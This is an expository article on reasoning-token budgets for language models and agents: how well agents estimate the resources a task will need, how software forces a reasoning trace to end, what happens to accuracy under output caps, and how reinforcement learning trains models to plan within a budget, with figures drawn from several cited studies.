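The models were poor at this even though they had an exact summary of what they had used. Gemini did best, in Warehouse, where its ranges contained the true amount about half the time. On SWE-bench, the task closest to everyday agent work, the best model's ranges contained it 44% of the time and the worst model's 6.5%.

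Skill at a task correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with skill at estimating the resources it would need. (In one place the paper says this figure is for the accuracy of the ranges, and in another it says the figure is for predictions of success or failure.) On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most problems, but GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate ranges, even though it solved fewer problems than every other model except Qwen. The correlation is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 combinations of model and environment, which would give a standard 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.7. The individual cases are probably better evidence that we can't assume a capable agent knows what resources a job will need.

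In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, at every stage of the work. Within a given environment, weaker models made more optimistic predictions than stronger ones. On runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

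This kind of optimism can leave an agent with too few tokens for its final report. An agent with 50,000 tokens left will start another piece of work if it expects that work to take 20,000. If the work actually takes 45,000, only 5,000 are left for a report that needs 20,000, and the agent may not realise this until it is too late.

Even so, the warnings were useful when they came. Lin and colleagues worked out what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model declared the task impossible.

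| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The last column gives the share of individual estimates, not of whole runs. Stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Most of the savings came from Warehouse and SWE-bench; Search-R1 runs were too short for an alarm to help.

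The likely reason late warnings could save so much is that one alarm is enough to stop a run. If a model has a 25% chance of declaring a doomed task impossible at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 68% chance of doing so at least once within four steps, even though most of its predictions would still be optimistic.

Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of the work. Suppose 100 jobs cost $2 each, 40 of them fail, and each success is worth $10. If early stopping halved the tokens spent on failures, it would save $40. If it also ended three jobs that would have succeeded, it would lose $30, leaving a net gain of $10. If each success were worth $20, the same policy would lose $20 overall. An agent that reported its doubts to the user instead of stopping could keep much of the saving and avoid some of the losses, but only if someone was there to reply.

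Training improved a small Qwen model's predictions of success more than its estimates of token use. On Sokoban, the model could at first tell whether a run would succeed only 25.5% of the time, and training on examples raised this to about 90%. The ranges it predicted for token use contained the true number 10.5% of the time at first and 47% after further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for better estimates. With reinforcement learning but no examples, the model either called every task impossible or produced answers in an invalid format. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when they moved to a different task. On SWE-bench, the trained model produced no ranges that could be scored.

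Lin and colleagues tested models that their makers have since replaced, so current ones may estimate better. An agent can also calculate a projection instead of relying on intuition. In Warehouse, the researchers compared the models' predictions with a projection that multiplied the average use per step so far by the number of steps left. The models usually predicted storage use better, but for money the projection was often about as good.

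The same arithmetic would help the agent with 40 files to audit. It planned to use 450,000 tokens on 25 files, or 18,000 each. If the first five files take 24,000 each, it has 330,000 left, enough for 13 more at that rate. The agent can then drop the seven least risky files from its plan and keep the 20,000 tokens for its report. Projection works here because the files are similar and the agent knows how many there are. It is much less useful to an agent looking for a single bug, which might turn up in the next file or not at all.

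## How is a model made to stop thinking, and how good is its answer then?

Developers who control the software that runs a model can end the reasoning trace themselves, which works more reliably than asking the model to follow a countdown.

When an open reasoning model finishes thinking, it normally writes a special marker, and everything after the marker is the answer. If the software adds the marker before the model does, the model usually goes on to answer as if it had written the marker itself, because it continues from the text so far regardless of who wrote it. Adding the marker requires access to token generation, so it is mostly an option for people who run open models and for the companies that run closed ones.

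### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced the term "budget forcing" while looking for the simplest way to reproduce what OpenAI had done with o1. They took an open model with 32 billion parameters and trained it for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace from one of Google's Gemini models. They then controlled the length of its thinking as follows:

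1. The software counts the tokens in the trace as the model writes it.
2. If the trace reaches a maximum length, the software adds the end-of-thinking marker, sometimes with the words "Final Answer:". The model then gives its best answer so far.
3. If the model tries to stop before a minimum length, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". The model then carries on thinking.

In one example, the model counts the letter "r" in "raspberry" and gets two. The software blocks the end-of-thinking marker and adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

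Prolonging the trace in this way raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two of the test's 30 problems. The improvement levelled off when the researchers blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

Budget forcing, which stops the trace, kept it within the token limit in every test run, whereas stating a limit in the prompt worked in only two runs out of five. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, but the model wrote longer steps when the limit was lower, so its total token use hardly changed.

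However, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) later found in *Does Thinking More always Help?* that repeatedly adding "Wait" to the traces of three small models could lower accuracy. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, but fell to 70.3% by about 16,000 tokens. Splitting a 16,000-token budget among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one prolonged attempt.

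These experiments extended traces that the model had already tried to end, so they don't show that a long trace is harmful when the model needs it. But they are a good reason for a model not to keep thinking merely because it has tokens left.

### What to insert at the cut

The marker alone is a rather abrupt way to end a train of thought, and developers have tried several ways to soften it.

Alibaba's Qwen team stops Qwen3's thinking by inserting a sentence written in the model's voice, followed by the end-of-thinking marker. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the sentence begins "Considering the limited time by the user" and says that the model has to give its solution now. The team didn't train Qwen3 to answer from an incomplete trace, but found that it could do so after training it both to think before answering and to answer directly.

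Sample code from Qwen does this by calling the model twice. The first call generates text up to the thinking budget. If the trace is unfinished, the code adds the sentence and the marker, and the second call continues from there. *REChart* (2026), a study of models that edit charts, still uses this method, inserting "Time is up." and a line about answering from the existing considerations.

The Qwen sentence may well be untrue, since the user might be in no hurry and know nothing about the developer's limit. It also includes no instruction to mention that the reasoning was cut short. A developer could easily add one, which would give the model a chance to qualify its answer.

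NVIDIA takes more care over where thinking is cut off. *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes software that counts thinking tokens and forces the end-of-thinking marker once the budget is used up. If the model is in the middle of a line, it gets up to 10% more tokens to finish the sentence, so a budget of 2,000 tokens can reach 2,200. Developers can also have the software add "Final answer:" after the marker.

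A clean cut doesn't guarantee that the model will stop thinking, though. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the model often made up for a short trace by writing a longer answer. With small budgets, it also tended to write a second end-of-thinking marker. NVIDIA fixed both problems by adding training examples with traces cut off after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, followed by the correct final answer. Its later Nemotron 3 models are also trained for budget control, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025).

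The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run open models on their own computers. In March 2026, *Handle reasoning budget* (pwilkin, 2026) added a thinking budget to the program, with an optional message to insert before the marker. pwilkin, one of the program's developers, tried it with Qwen3.5 9B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using the message "... reasoning budget exceeded, need to answer."

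| Setting | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Unlimited reasoning | 93% |
| Reasoning cut off, with the message | 89% |
| No reasoning | 88% |
| Reasoning cut off, without the message | 79% |

Without the message, the model did worse than if it hadn't reasoned at all. These were informal early tests of one model, but the message made a difference of about 16 problems, which is probably too many to be chance. Budgets of 400 and 1,000 tokens gave similar results. Another user reported that a small Qwen model sometimes kept thinking in its answer unless the message ended with a line break.

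A few days later, ggml-org's *Feature Request* (2026) called the message a "cosmetic suffix" because it arrives exactly when the budget runs out, leaving the model no tokens to conclude its reasoning. The test results suggest that the message is more than cosmetic. It comes too late to change the trace, but the model still reads it before writing the answer. The request's proposal to send the message a little before the limit still makes sense, because the model could then settle on a result while it was still thinking.

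Another user suggested making the marker gradually more likely as the limit approaches, so that the model would stop at a natural break. pwilkin replied that people had tried this and found that the increase had no effect up to some point, and then the model stopped abruptly, so the method amounted to a delayed hard limit.

Even an empty trace can affect the answer. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of decisions about images and video, compared models' normal setting for turning thinking off with a thinking prompt whose trace was left empty. The models wrote no reasoning in either case, but for several of them the empty trace lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points.

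Software can also get an answer without stopping the trace. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a method for short decisions in which the software copies the model's working state at set points, such as 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. It adds a stop sentence to each copy and reads the answer while the original continues. If the deadline comes at 1,500 tokens, the software already has the answer from 1,024. This is close to anytime behaviour, although the answers don't necessarily improve from one point to the next. The method would take much more computation if each answer were a long report instead of a single choice.

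### When the output cap leaves no room for an answer

Budget forcing at least gives the model a chance to answer, which an ordinary output cap does not. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy models lose under such a cap, where the trace and the answer must share one allowance (the "coupling" of the title).

They divide a model's responses at a given budget into those that finish and those that the cap cuts off. If *b* is the budget, *F*(*b*) is the share of traces that finish, *A*₁ is the accuracy of finished responses and *A*₂ is the accuracy of the rest, then

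accuracy at *b* = *F*(*b*) × *A*₁ + (1 − *F*(*b*)) × *A*₂.

This is a weighted average, but it helps separate how well the model reasons from how often it finishes, two things that a single score combines.

Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with a cap of 512 tokens. It finished 37.4% of its responses, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the responses that hit the cap, 31.8% were right. The overall accuracy was therefore

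0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%.

With thinking turned off, the same model got 93.1% right and used only 152 tokens on average. Thinking did even worse by comparison at a cap of 256 tokens, with 18.0% right against 87.5% without it, because almost no traces finished.

It may seem odd that nearly a third of the truncated responses were right. The model hadn't given those answers in the normal way. The researchers' software searched the unfinished text for an answer and, if it found nothing better, took the last number. A person reading the broken-off text would probably not have known which number to trust. (The paper also gives an accuracy of under 6% without this search. That can't be the accuracy of all responses, since 37% finished and nearly all of those were right. It may count only answers with an explicit label, which about 6% of responses had.)

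The formula can also show how many traces would have to finish before thinking was worthwhile. If *D* is the accuracy of direct answers, thinking breaks even when

*F*(*b*) = (*D* − *A*₂) / (*A*₁ − *A*₂).

At 512 tokens, that is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. Only 37% finished. The two settings scored the same at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where thinking used about five times as many tokens.

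The traces that finish within 512 tokens are mostly for easier problems, so we can't conclude that the other 63% would also have been 99% accurate with more room. A developer considering a larger budget therefore has to measure all three numbers in the formula at that budget, rather than only raising *F*(*b*).

On MATH-500, a harder set of competition-style problems, direct answers still scored higher than thinking at 2,048 tokens, 68.4% to 54.8%. At 4,096 tokens, thinking scored slightly higher, 71.0% to 68.6%. Larger models did worse under a tight cap because they wrote longer traces. With a cap of 512 tokens on GSM8K, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model finished under 1% of its traces and scored 18.4%, although it could answer 95.5% of the questions correctly when answering directly.

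To address this, Nie and colleagues gave the answer a separate token budget. Their software first prompts the model for a direct answer and uses it if the model finishes within a small token limit. Otherwise, the model thinks, and if its trace reaches the thinking limit, the software passes the unfinished trace back to the model with thinking turned off and prompts it for an answer.

The test used 106 of the harder MATH-500 problems, on which every trace hit a limit of 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was 10.4% when software could only search the truncated trace, and 35.8% when the model read the trace and answered in a separate pass. The truncated traces evidently contained useful work that never reached the reader because of the cap. The separate pass allowed up to 256 extra tokens for the answer, which is few for such a large gain. The model also had to process the trace again, which takes some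 extra compute but doesn't count as output.

### Can an unfinished trace be worse than none?

*The Coupling Tax* mostly concerns cases where the model never gives an answer. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that incomplete reasoning "actively misleads" models. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on AIME problems. The developers have since replaced all four models.

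Researchers measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. At 50%, DeepSeek got 17% of the problems right with truncated reasoning and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. At 30%, the scores were 7% and 47%. Gemini, at 10%, scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 67% without reasoning.

Cutting Grok's token budget seemed to lower its scores only a little. It scored 80% to 90% with 30% of its normal budget, and still reached 83% with ordinary reasoning at 10%. Its unrestricted traces may have contained a lot of checking it didn't need, or it may have adapted to the limit in some other way. Su and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

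The DeepSeek result doesn't establish that the partial reasoning misled the model. The researchers don't describe ending the trace and asking for an answer. If the limit stopped DeepSeek before it had answered, the response would count as wrong even if all its reasoning up to then was sound. To show that a partial trace is misleading, they would need to give the model the trace, let it answer, and find that it did worse than with no trace. The llama.cpp test without a message is closer to that, but even there the cause may have been the awkward cut rather than the content of the reasoning.

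Su and colleagues also based each limit on the model's normal token use in that condition, so "50%" meant a different number of tokens with and without reasoning. The percentages are all consistent with a set of about 30 problems, in which case DeepSeek would have got 5 and 16 right at half budget. That is still a large difference, but it isn't a precise estimate of how much truncation lowers accuracy.

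### Reasoning that crowds out code

A model can run out of tokens even under a generous cap. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models 32,000 tokens per response and counted how often the reasoning trace used them all, leaving no code. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks ranged from simple functions to competitive programming and included some short questions about what a piece of code does.

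Most models rarely overflowed on the simple functions, although OpenReason-7B, a small NVIDIA model, overflowed on 27.7% of them. Overflow was common on the harder tasks. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses ran to 32,000 tokens without reaching an answer. Some models also overflowed often on questions with very short answers, so the length of the code can't be the main cause.

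Model size clearly affected how often Qwen3 models overflowed. The 8-billion-parameter model overflowed on 21.4% of tasks on average, while the 32-billion-parameter model almost never did on the easier benchmarks. The larger model solved 25 to 30 percentage points more of the competitive programming problems with reasoning than without it.

Twist and colleagues then forced the models to stop thinking at budgets from zero to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000, by adding the end-of-thinking marker whenever a trace reached the budget. CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model trained to reason about code, gained the most, solving almost 20 percentage points more of the tasks. For most models, accuracy rose quickly over the first few thousand tokens of thinking and then levelled off. The exception was OpenReason-7B, which did best on average with no thinking.

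Forcing the models to answer also reduced the number of tokens they used per correct answer. Llama-R1-8B used about 300,000 tokens per correct answer in its normal setting, including those used on failures, and about 61,000 with its best thinking budget. The researchers picked the best budget for each model after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance should expect a somewhat smaller reduction.

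Asking for brevity was much less reliable. When the prompt told models to use no more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the share of traces over that length fell substantially for only one model, from 36% to 22%, and OpenReason-7B's traces got longer. A prompt to consider only the main points cut Qwen3-8B's overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% with little effect on accuracy. But under that prompt and a similar one, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 17 to 19 percentage points, though it had rarely overflowed without them.

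### Why do some studies find steady gains from longer reasoning?

Several recent experiments seem to contradict the ones above. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of AI agents cooperate to deal with a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of games without thinking, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no limit. In *S1Arena-MM*, thinking raised accuracy on images for all 13 models tested, even with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

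Part of the explanation is how the researchers cut the model off and whether it could then answer. Two studies of school maths show how much this can matter. Nie and colleagues capped the output at 256 tokens and measured 18.0% accuracy. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) limited only the thinking to 256 tokens, forced the end-of-thinking marker and then let the model answer. Their model's accuracy on the same kind of problem was 74% without a limit, and it kept at least 95% of that with the limit.

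They used an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a gap. Their model could write up to 10,000 tokens in total, so it had plenty of room to keep reasoning in the answer, as NVIDIA's model did before its extra training. They don't report how long the answers were. The result shows that a model can do well after a short trace, but not necessarily that 256 tokens of reasoning are enough.

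| Study | What ended the trace | Could the model then answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, school maths | Output cap of 512 tokens | No | 57% right with thinking, 93% without |
| Su and colleagues, competition maths | Half the normal number of tokens | Not guaranteed | DeepSeek 17% right with reasoning, 53% without |
| Twist and colleagues, code | Output cap of 32,000 tokens | No | More than half of responses empty in the worst cases |
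| Twist and colleagues, code | Forced marker | Yes | Gain of up to almost 20 points over normal reasoning |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, competition maths | Forced marker | Yes | Accuracy rises with longer traces, then levels off |
| Oladri and colleagues, school maths | Forced marker | Yes | Little change from 256 tokens upward |

When unfinished responses count as wrong, a test at a small budget may mainly measure how many responses finish. In an extreme example from *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), which studies a method for shortening reasoning, 78% to 100% of the original models' responses were unfinished at a budget of 1,024 tokens. The method could hardly show any saving at that budget, because almost every trace ended at the limit whether or not the method worked.

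The results also depend on the task. A model that can already answer 93% of school maths questions directly has little to gain from thinking, but could lose a lot of accuracy if its thinking is capped. The bomb game is different, because teams have to keep several actions correct as the situation changes. Even there, a small amount of thinking led agents to act more often but not more accurately. With the limit of 4,096 tokens, 41 of the 216 games ran out of time, down from 75, but 109 ended in a wrong action, up from 97.

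The measured effect of trace length on accuracy depends on whether researchers change the length or only observe it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that forcing longer traces raised accuracy on AIME. But when they instead resampled until the model produced a trace under a given length, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, a long trace can indicate that the model made mistakes, even when the extra thinking is helping.

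### Traces that never finish

For some traces, a bigger budget would only add to the bill. Oladri and colleagues also gave their DeepSeek model 200 AIME problems with no limit on thinking except the overall ceiling of 10,000 tokens. The results split into two very different groups:

| Outcome | Problems | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finished thinking | 113 | About 4,100 | 96.5% |
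| Still thinking at 10,000 tokens | 87 | 10,000 | 11.5% |

The formula from *The Coupling Tax* also fits here: 0.565 × 96.5% + 0.435 × 11.5% gives the overall accuracy of 59.5%. By these averages, the unfinished traces used about 65% of all tokens and produced 10 of the 119 correct answers.

The model was less likely to finish harder problems, but difficulty only partly explained the split. A problem's position in the competition, where later problems are harder, explained less than 19% of the variation. To check that the model hadn't simply memorised old problems, the researchers also tested it on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training. It finished 11 of the 30 problems, and got all 11 right and none of the other 19.

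Some of the traces that hit the 10,000-token ceiling may have been making slow progress and might eventually have finished. But the code study suggests that many traces like these are stuck. Twist and colleagues found repetitive loops in 94% of the traces that filled all 32,000 tokens, counting a loop only if the repeated text was at least 2,000 characters long and occurred at least three times. There is little reason to expect that doubling the budget would help a model that is repeating itself like that.

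The problem seems to be worst in small models. In tests for the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes reasoned indefinitely, and without a limit they scored close to zero. Mellum2's developers set a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens, which they called generous but arbitrary. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own output, since larger models in the same families stop much more reliably.

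Forcing a stuck model to stop thinking can improve its accuracy as well as save tokens. A llama.cpp user who ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the 2025 AIME reported 3 correct answers out of 30 with unlimited reasoning and 10 with a budget of 1,000 tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports smaller gains for an NVIDIA model that handles images, video and sound as well as text. With a thinking budget of 13,000 tokens and a short grace period, the model's score rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on a test of visual maths and from 67.5% to 70.3% on video questions. NVIDIA thinks this may be because the budget ended loops early and trimmed needlessly long traces.

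Ideally, a developer would recognise a trace that won't finish before it has used thousands of tokens. Oladri and colleagues trained a probe to do this from the model's internal activity after as few as 50 tokens. Given one trace that would finish and one that wouldn't, the probe identified which was which about 61% of the time, only slightly better than chance. A developer who stopped traces on that basis would throw away many good answers.

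Software can detect a loop more reliably once it has started. Of the traces in the code study that ran past 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer, 99% contained no detected loop, so stopping only the loops should rarely interrupt useful work. (The detector looked for repetition at the end of each trace, though, so it would have missed a model that looped for a while and then recovered.)

The software can also always detect whether the model ended the trace or the limit did. On the AIME problems, answers were almost always right when the model ended the trace and usually wrong when the limit did. This information is much less useful on easy questions, where a model can do well after a forced stop. Still, the software can easily record how the trace ended and could report it to the user along with the answer.

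## Can a model be trained to plan within its budget?

Forcing a reasoning trace to end gets an answer from a model that hasn't planned to finish within its budget. Training might teach a model to finish in time without being forced.

Most attempts to train a model to plan within its budget use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For reasoning models, Raschka explains, an automatic check such as a maths program or a set of software tests usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reasoning trace doesn't affect the score, so the model can reason in whatever way works.

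### What a cut-off attempt teaches

Training also needs an output cap, because long attempts use a lot of compute. An attempt that hits the cap has no answer, so it normally gets no reward.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets three right answers and two wrong ones, while the token cap cuts off the other three attempts. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average score is 0.375. GRPO, a common training method, compares each score with this average, so training makes the three right answers more likely and the other five attempts less likely. One of the cut-off attempts may have been one line short of the right answer and another stuck in a loop, but both get the same score as a wrong answer.

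*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and two universities, treats this as noise, because it punishes sound reasoning merely for being long. One remedy is masking, which means leaving cut-off attempts out of the update altogether. The recipe also has a penalty that grows as an attempt nears the cap, so that the score falls gradually. For an attempt of *L* tokens, the penalty is

- 0 if *L* is at most 16,384
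- (16,384 − *L*) / 4,096 if *L* is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if *L* is any higher.

Training adds this to a score of 1 for a right answer or −1 for anything else.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,000 | −0.39 | 0.61 | −1.39 |
| 20,000 | −0.88 | 0.12 | −1.88 |

An attempt that reaches the 20,480-token cap without an answer scores −2. A right answer just below the cap still scores higher than a short wrong one, so the model has no incentive to give up on a problem it could solve with a little more work.

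Masking raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%, and the penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. With all the researchers' changes, the model scored 50%. They added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

### A fixed cap makes a model brief

A good score near the training cap doesn't show how well a model would do with a higher cap. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths problems with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, then tested it on AIME problems with caps of up to 64,000. It compared four ways of handling attempts that were cut off.

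| Treatment of cut-off attempts in training | Right with 8,000 tokens | Right with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before this training) | 9% | 79% |
| Score of zero | 50% | 57% |
| Masking | 38% | 60% |
| Growing penalty | 44% | 50% |
| Forced answer | 7% | 77% |

The margins of error are mostly around ten points either way, so the middle three rows may not really differ. The penalty also covered only the last 512 tokens, a much narrower range than in the original recipe. But all three treatments made the model far better at the token cap used in training and far worse when it had plenty of tokens. The researchers call this loss "budget internalization" and also found it in small models from Google and NVIDIA.

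With 64,000 tokens available, the trained model used only about 6,200 on average, compared with 27,300 before training. Repeatedly adding "Wait" to prolong the traces of a version trained with a 4,000-token cap didn't change its AIME score at 64,000 tokens.

Forcing answers during training avoided the loss but also eliminated the gain. In that version, the training software closed each unfinished trace and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer. The final test used an ordinary cap with no forced answer. That probably explains the 7%, because training had given the model little incentive to end its own traces.

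The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own successful answers. The model scored 83% with 64,000 tokens when these answers came from traces that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, but only 40% when they came from longer traces that software had cut at about 4,000. NVIDIA, as described above, added cut-off traces to a model's training to help it answer after a forced stop. Adding them may be safer when the training data also contains plenty of complete long traces, but Zavidnyi and colleagues didn't test a mixture.

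Training a model to write less sometimes lowers its accuracy only slightly. On graduate-level science questions, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap and a score of zero for cut-off attempts wrote about 4,600 tokens instead of 11,200, and its accuracy with a 64,000-token budget fell by only 2.2 percentage points. On programming problems, it wrote 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300, and its accuracy fell by one point. A developer whose tasks are mostly like these might be happy with that trade.

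A model that always writes about 6,000 tokens isn't planning, because it would overrun a budget of 3,000 and leave most of a budget of 60,000 unused. To plan, it has to change its behavior when the budget changes, so its training has to include different budgets.

### Stating the budget during training

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the number chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. If *n* is the requested length and *y* is the length the model actually writes, the score is

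1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × |*n* − *y*|.

A right answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens in either direction therefore scores 0.7. The drawback of this version, L1-Exact, is that a model that solves an easy problem in 300 tokens scores higher if it pads the response to the requested 2,000.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit. A wrong answer scores zero. A right one scores

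0.5 + *α* × (*n* − *y*), kept between 0 and 1,

where *α* sets the price of each token. If *α* is again 0.0003 and the limit is 2,000, a right answer scores 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.35 at 2,500. The limit is soft, since a right answer that overruns a little still scores more than a wrong one that doesn't.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 maths questions, for 700 steps with the exact-length score and another 120 with the upper limit. L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the requested length on maths, but off by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Overruns and underruns can cancel out in these averages, so an individual response may miss by more. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same starting model under budget forcing.

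The models also reasoned differently when they had fewer tokens. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. This change is closer to planning than just stopping sooner would be, and dropping the checks first is probably sensible. But a reader would want to know that a short answer has been checked less.

Training a model to plan within its budget mainly lowers its accuracy on problems that need long reasoning. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with no budget enforced, L1-Exact scored 24.2% and L1-Max 27.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.0% for the model they were trained from. L1's training budgets never exceeded 4,000 tokens, so this looks like the same loss that Zavidnyi and colleagues found under a fixed cap.

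At least one company has used L1's method with larger budgets. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model for about 300 steps with L1's exact-length score and 100 with its upper-limit score, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A model told its budget in the prompt must still estimate how much it has used. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore inserts eight special tokens into the response at equal intervals, each indicating what fraction of the budget remains. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the model gets an update every 500. Markers at fixed fractions worked better than no markers or markers every 50 or 250 tokens.

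They trained the model in two stages. It first imitated 41,000 worked solutions with the markers already in place, which taught it what the markers meant. Reinforcement learning followed on 14,000 maths problems, with budgets that shrank from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and then a mixture of all four. The score has three parts: 0.7 for a right answer, 0.15 for the correct format, and up to 0.15 for length. The length part is

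0.15 × max(0, 1 − *γ* × ((*B* − *y*)/*B*)²),

where *B* is the budget and *y* the length, and *γ* is 1 for a response within budget and 16 for one that overruns. A response 25% below budget keeps 94% of the length score, while one 25% over loses all of it. That asymmetry seems right, because unused tokens are a much smaller problem than a missing answer.

The smaller of Wen and colleagues' two models finished within budget on 95% of competition-style maths problems when it had 4,000 tokens, and on 80% when it had 2,000. They report an average accuracy gain of 4.2% over the original models on two of the three maths tests. There was no clear gain on AIME problems, perhaps because telling a model how many tokens it has isn't enough to let it shorten a hard solution. The method needs an extra training stage and modified software to insert the markers. That software also used budget forcing on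 any trace that overran, so the method did not rely on training alone to enforce the budget.

*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that searches for information. In early training, the agent's input at the start of each turn includes its total budget, how much it has used and how much remains. A prompt instructs it to assess whether it has enough information to answer and whether another search is worth the budget it would use. Later training removes both the counter and the prompt, and the deployed agent runs without them. That saves tokens, but it is an odd choice if the software can supply an exact count with almost no overhead.

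### Training for a stop at an unknown moment

Sometimes nobody can tell the model its budget in advance, for example because a busy service may interrupt it. Training can then aim to make the reasoning trace useful wherever it is cut off.

In a method called Elastic Reasoning, Xu and colleagues trained a model with separate budgets of about 1,000 tokens each for the trace and the answer. If the trace reached its limit, the software used budget forcing to get an answer. The score depended only on how well the model did the task, with no bonus for brevity. Reasoning that would have come after the cutoff couldn't improve the answer, so training encouraged the model to put its most informative reasoning first.

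Training on maths took only 200 steps. With no token limit at test time, the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.0% on the 2024 AIME, which is better than either L1 model. It scored six points lower than the original model and used 32% fewer tokens. A larger model trained on code solved 58.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 58.1% before training, while its average response fell from 17,800 tokens to 11,100.

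The code model also learned to answer after a forced stop. The original solved under 10% of the programming problems when its total budget was below 4,000 tokens, even with room reserved for the answer. The trained model solved 37% with 1,000 tokens of thinking and 47% with 4,000. Xu and colleagues also tested the maths model by having one version, original or trained, write the trace and the other write the answer. Training had improved both the traces and the answers, but it had improved the answers more, especially after short traces. Much of the gain therefore came from making better use of unfinished reasoning.

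This seems to conflict with the forced-answer result in the table above, where the model got almost nothing right at its training cap. The results probably differ because the tests were different. Xu and colleagues forced an answer when they tested their models on small budgets, as they had in training, so the models didn't have to finish thinking in time by themselves. A developer who trains a model this way should keep the forced stop in the finished product for small budgets.

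In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored each reasoning trace at several stopping points. Their method can draw these points at random from a chosen distribution, but the main experiments used four fixed ones, at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each point, the model wrote four short answers from the trace so far, and each answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

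Suppose all four points count equally. A trace that contains the solution by 3,500 tokens would score 0, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. A trace that reaches it only at 7,000 tokens would average 0.25. The score therefore rewards finding the answer early, although it contains no penalty for length. The model would also lose points if it found the right answer and then abandoned it.

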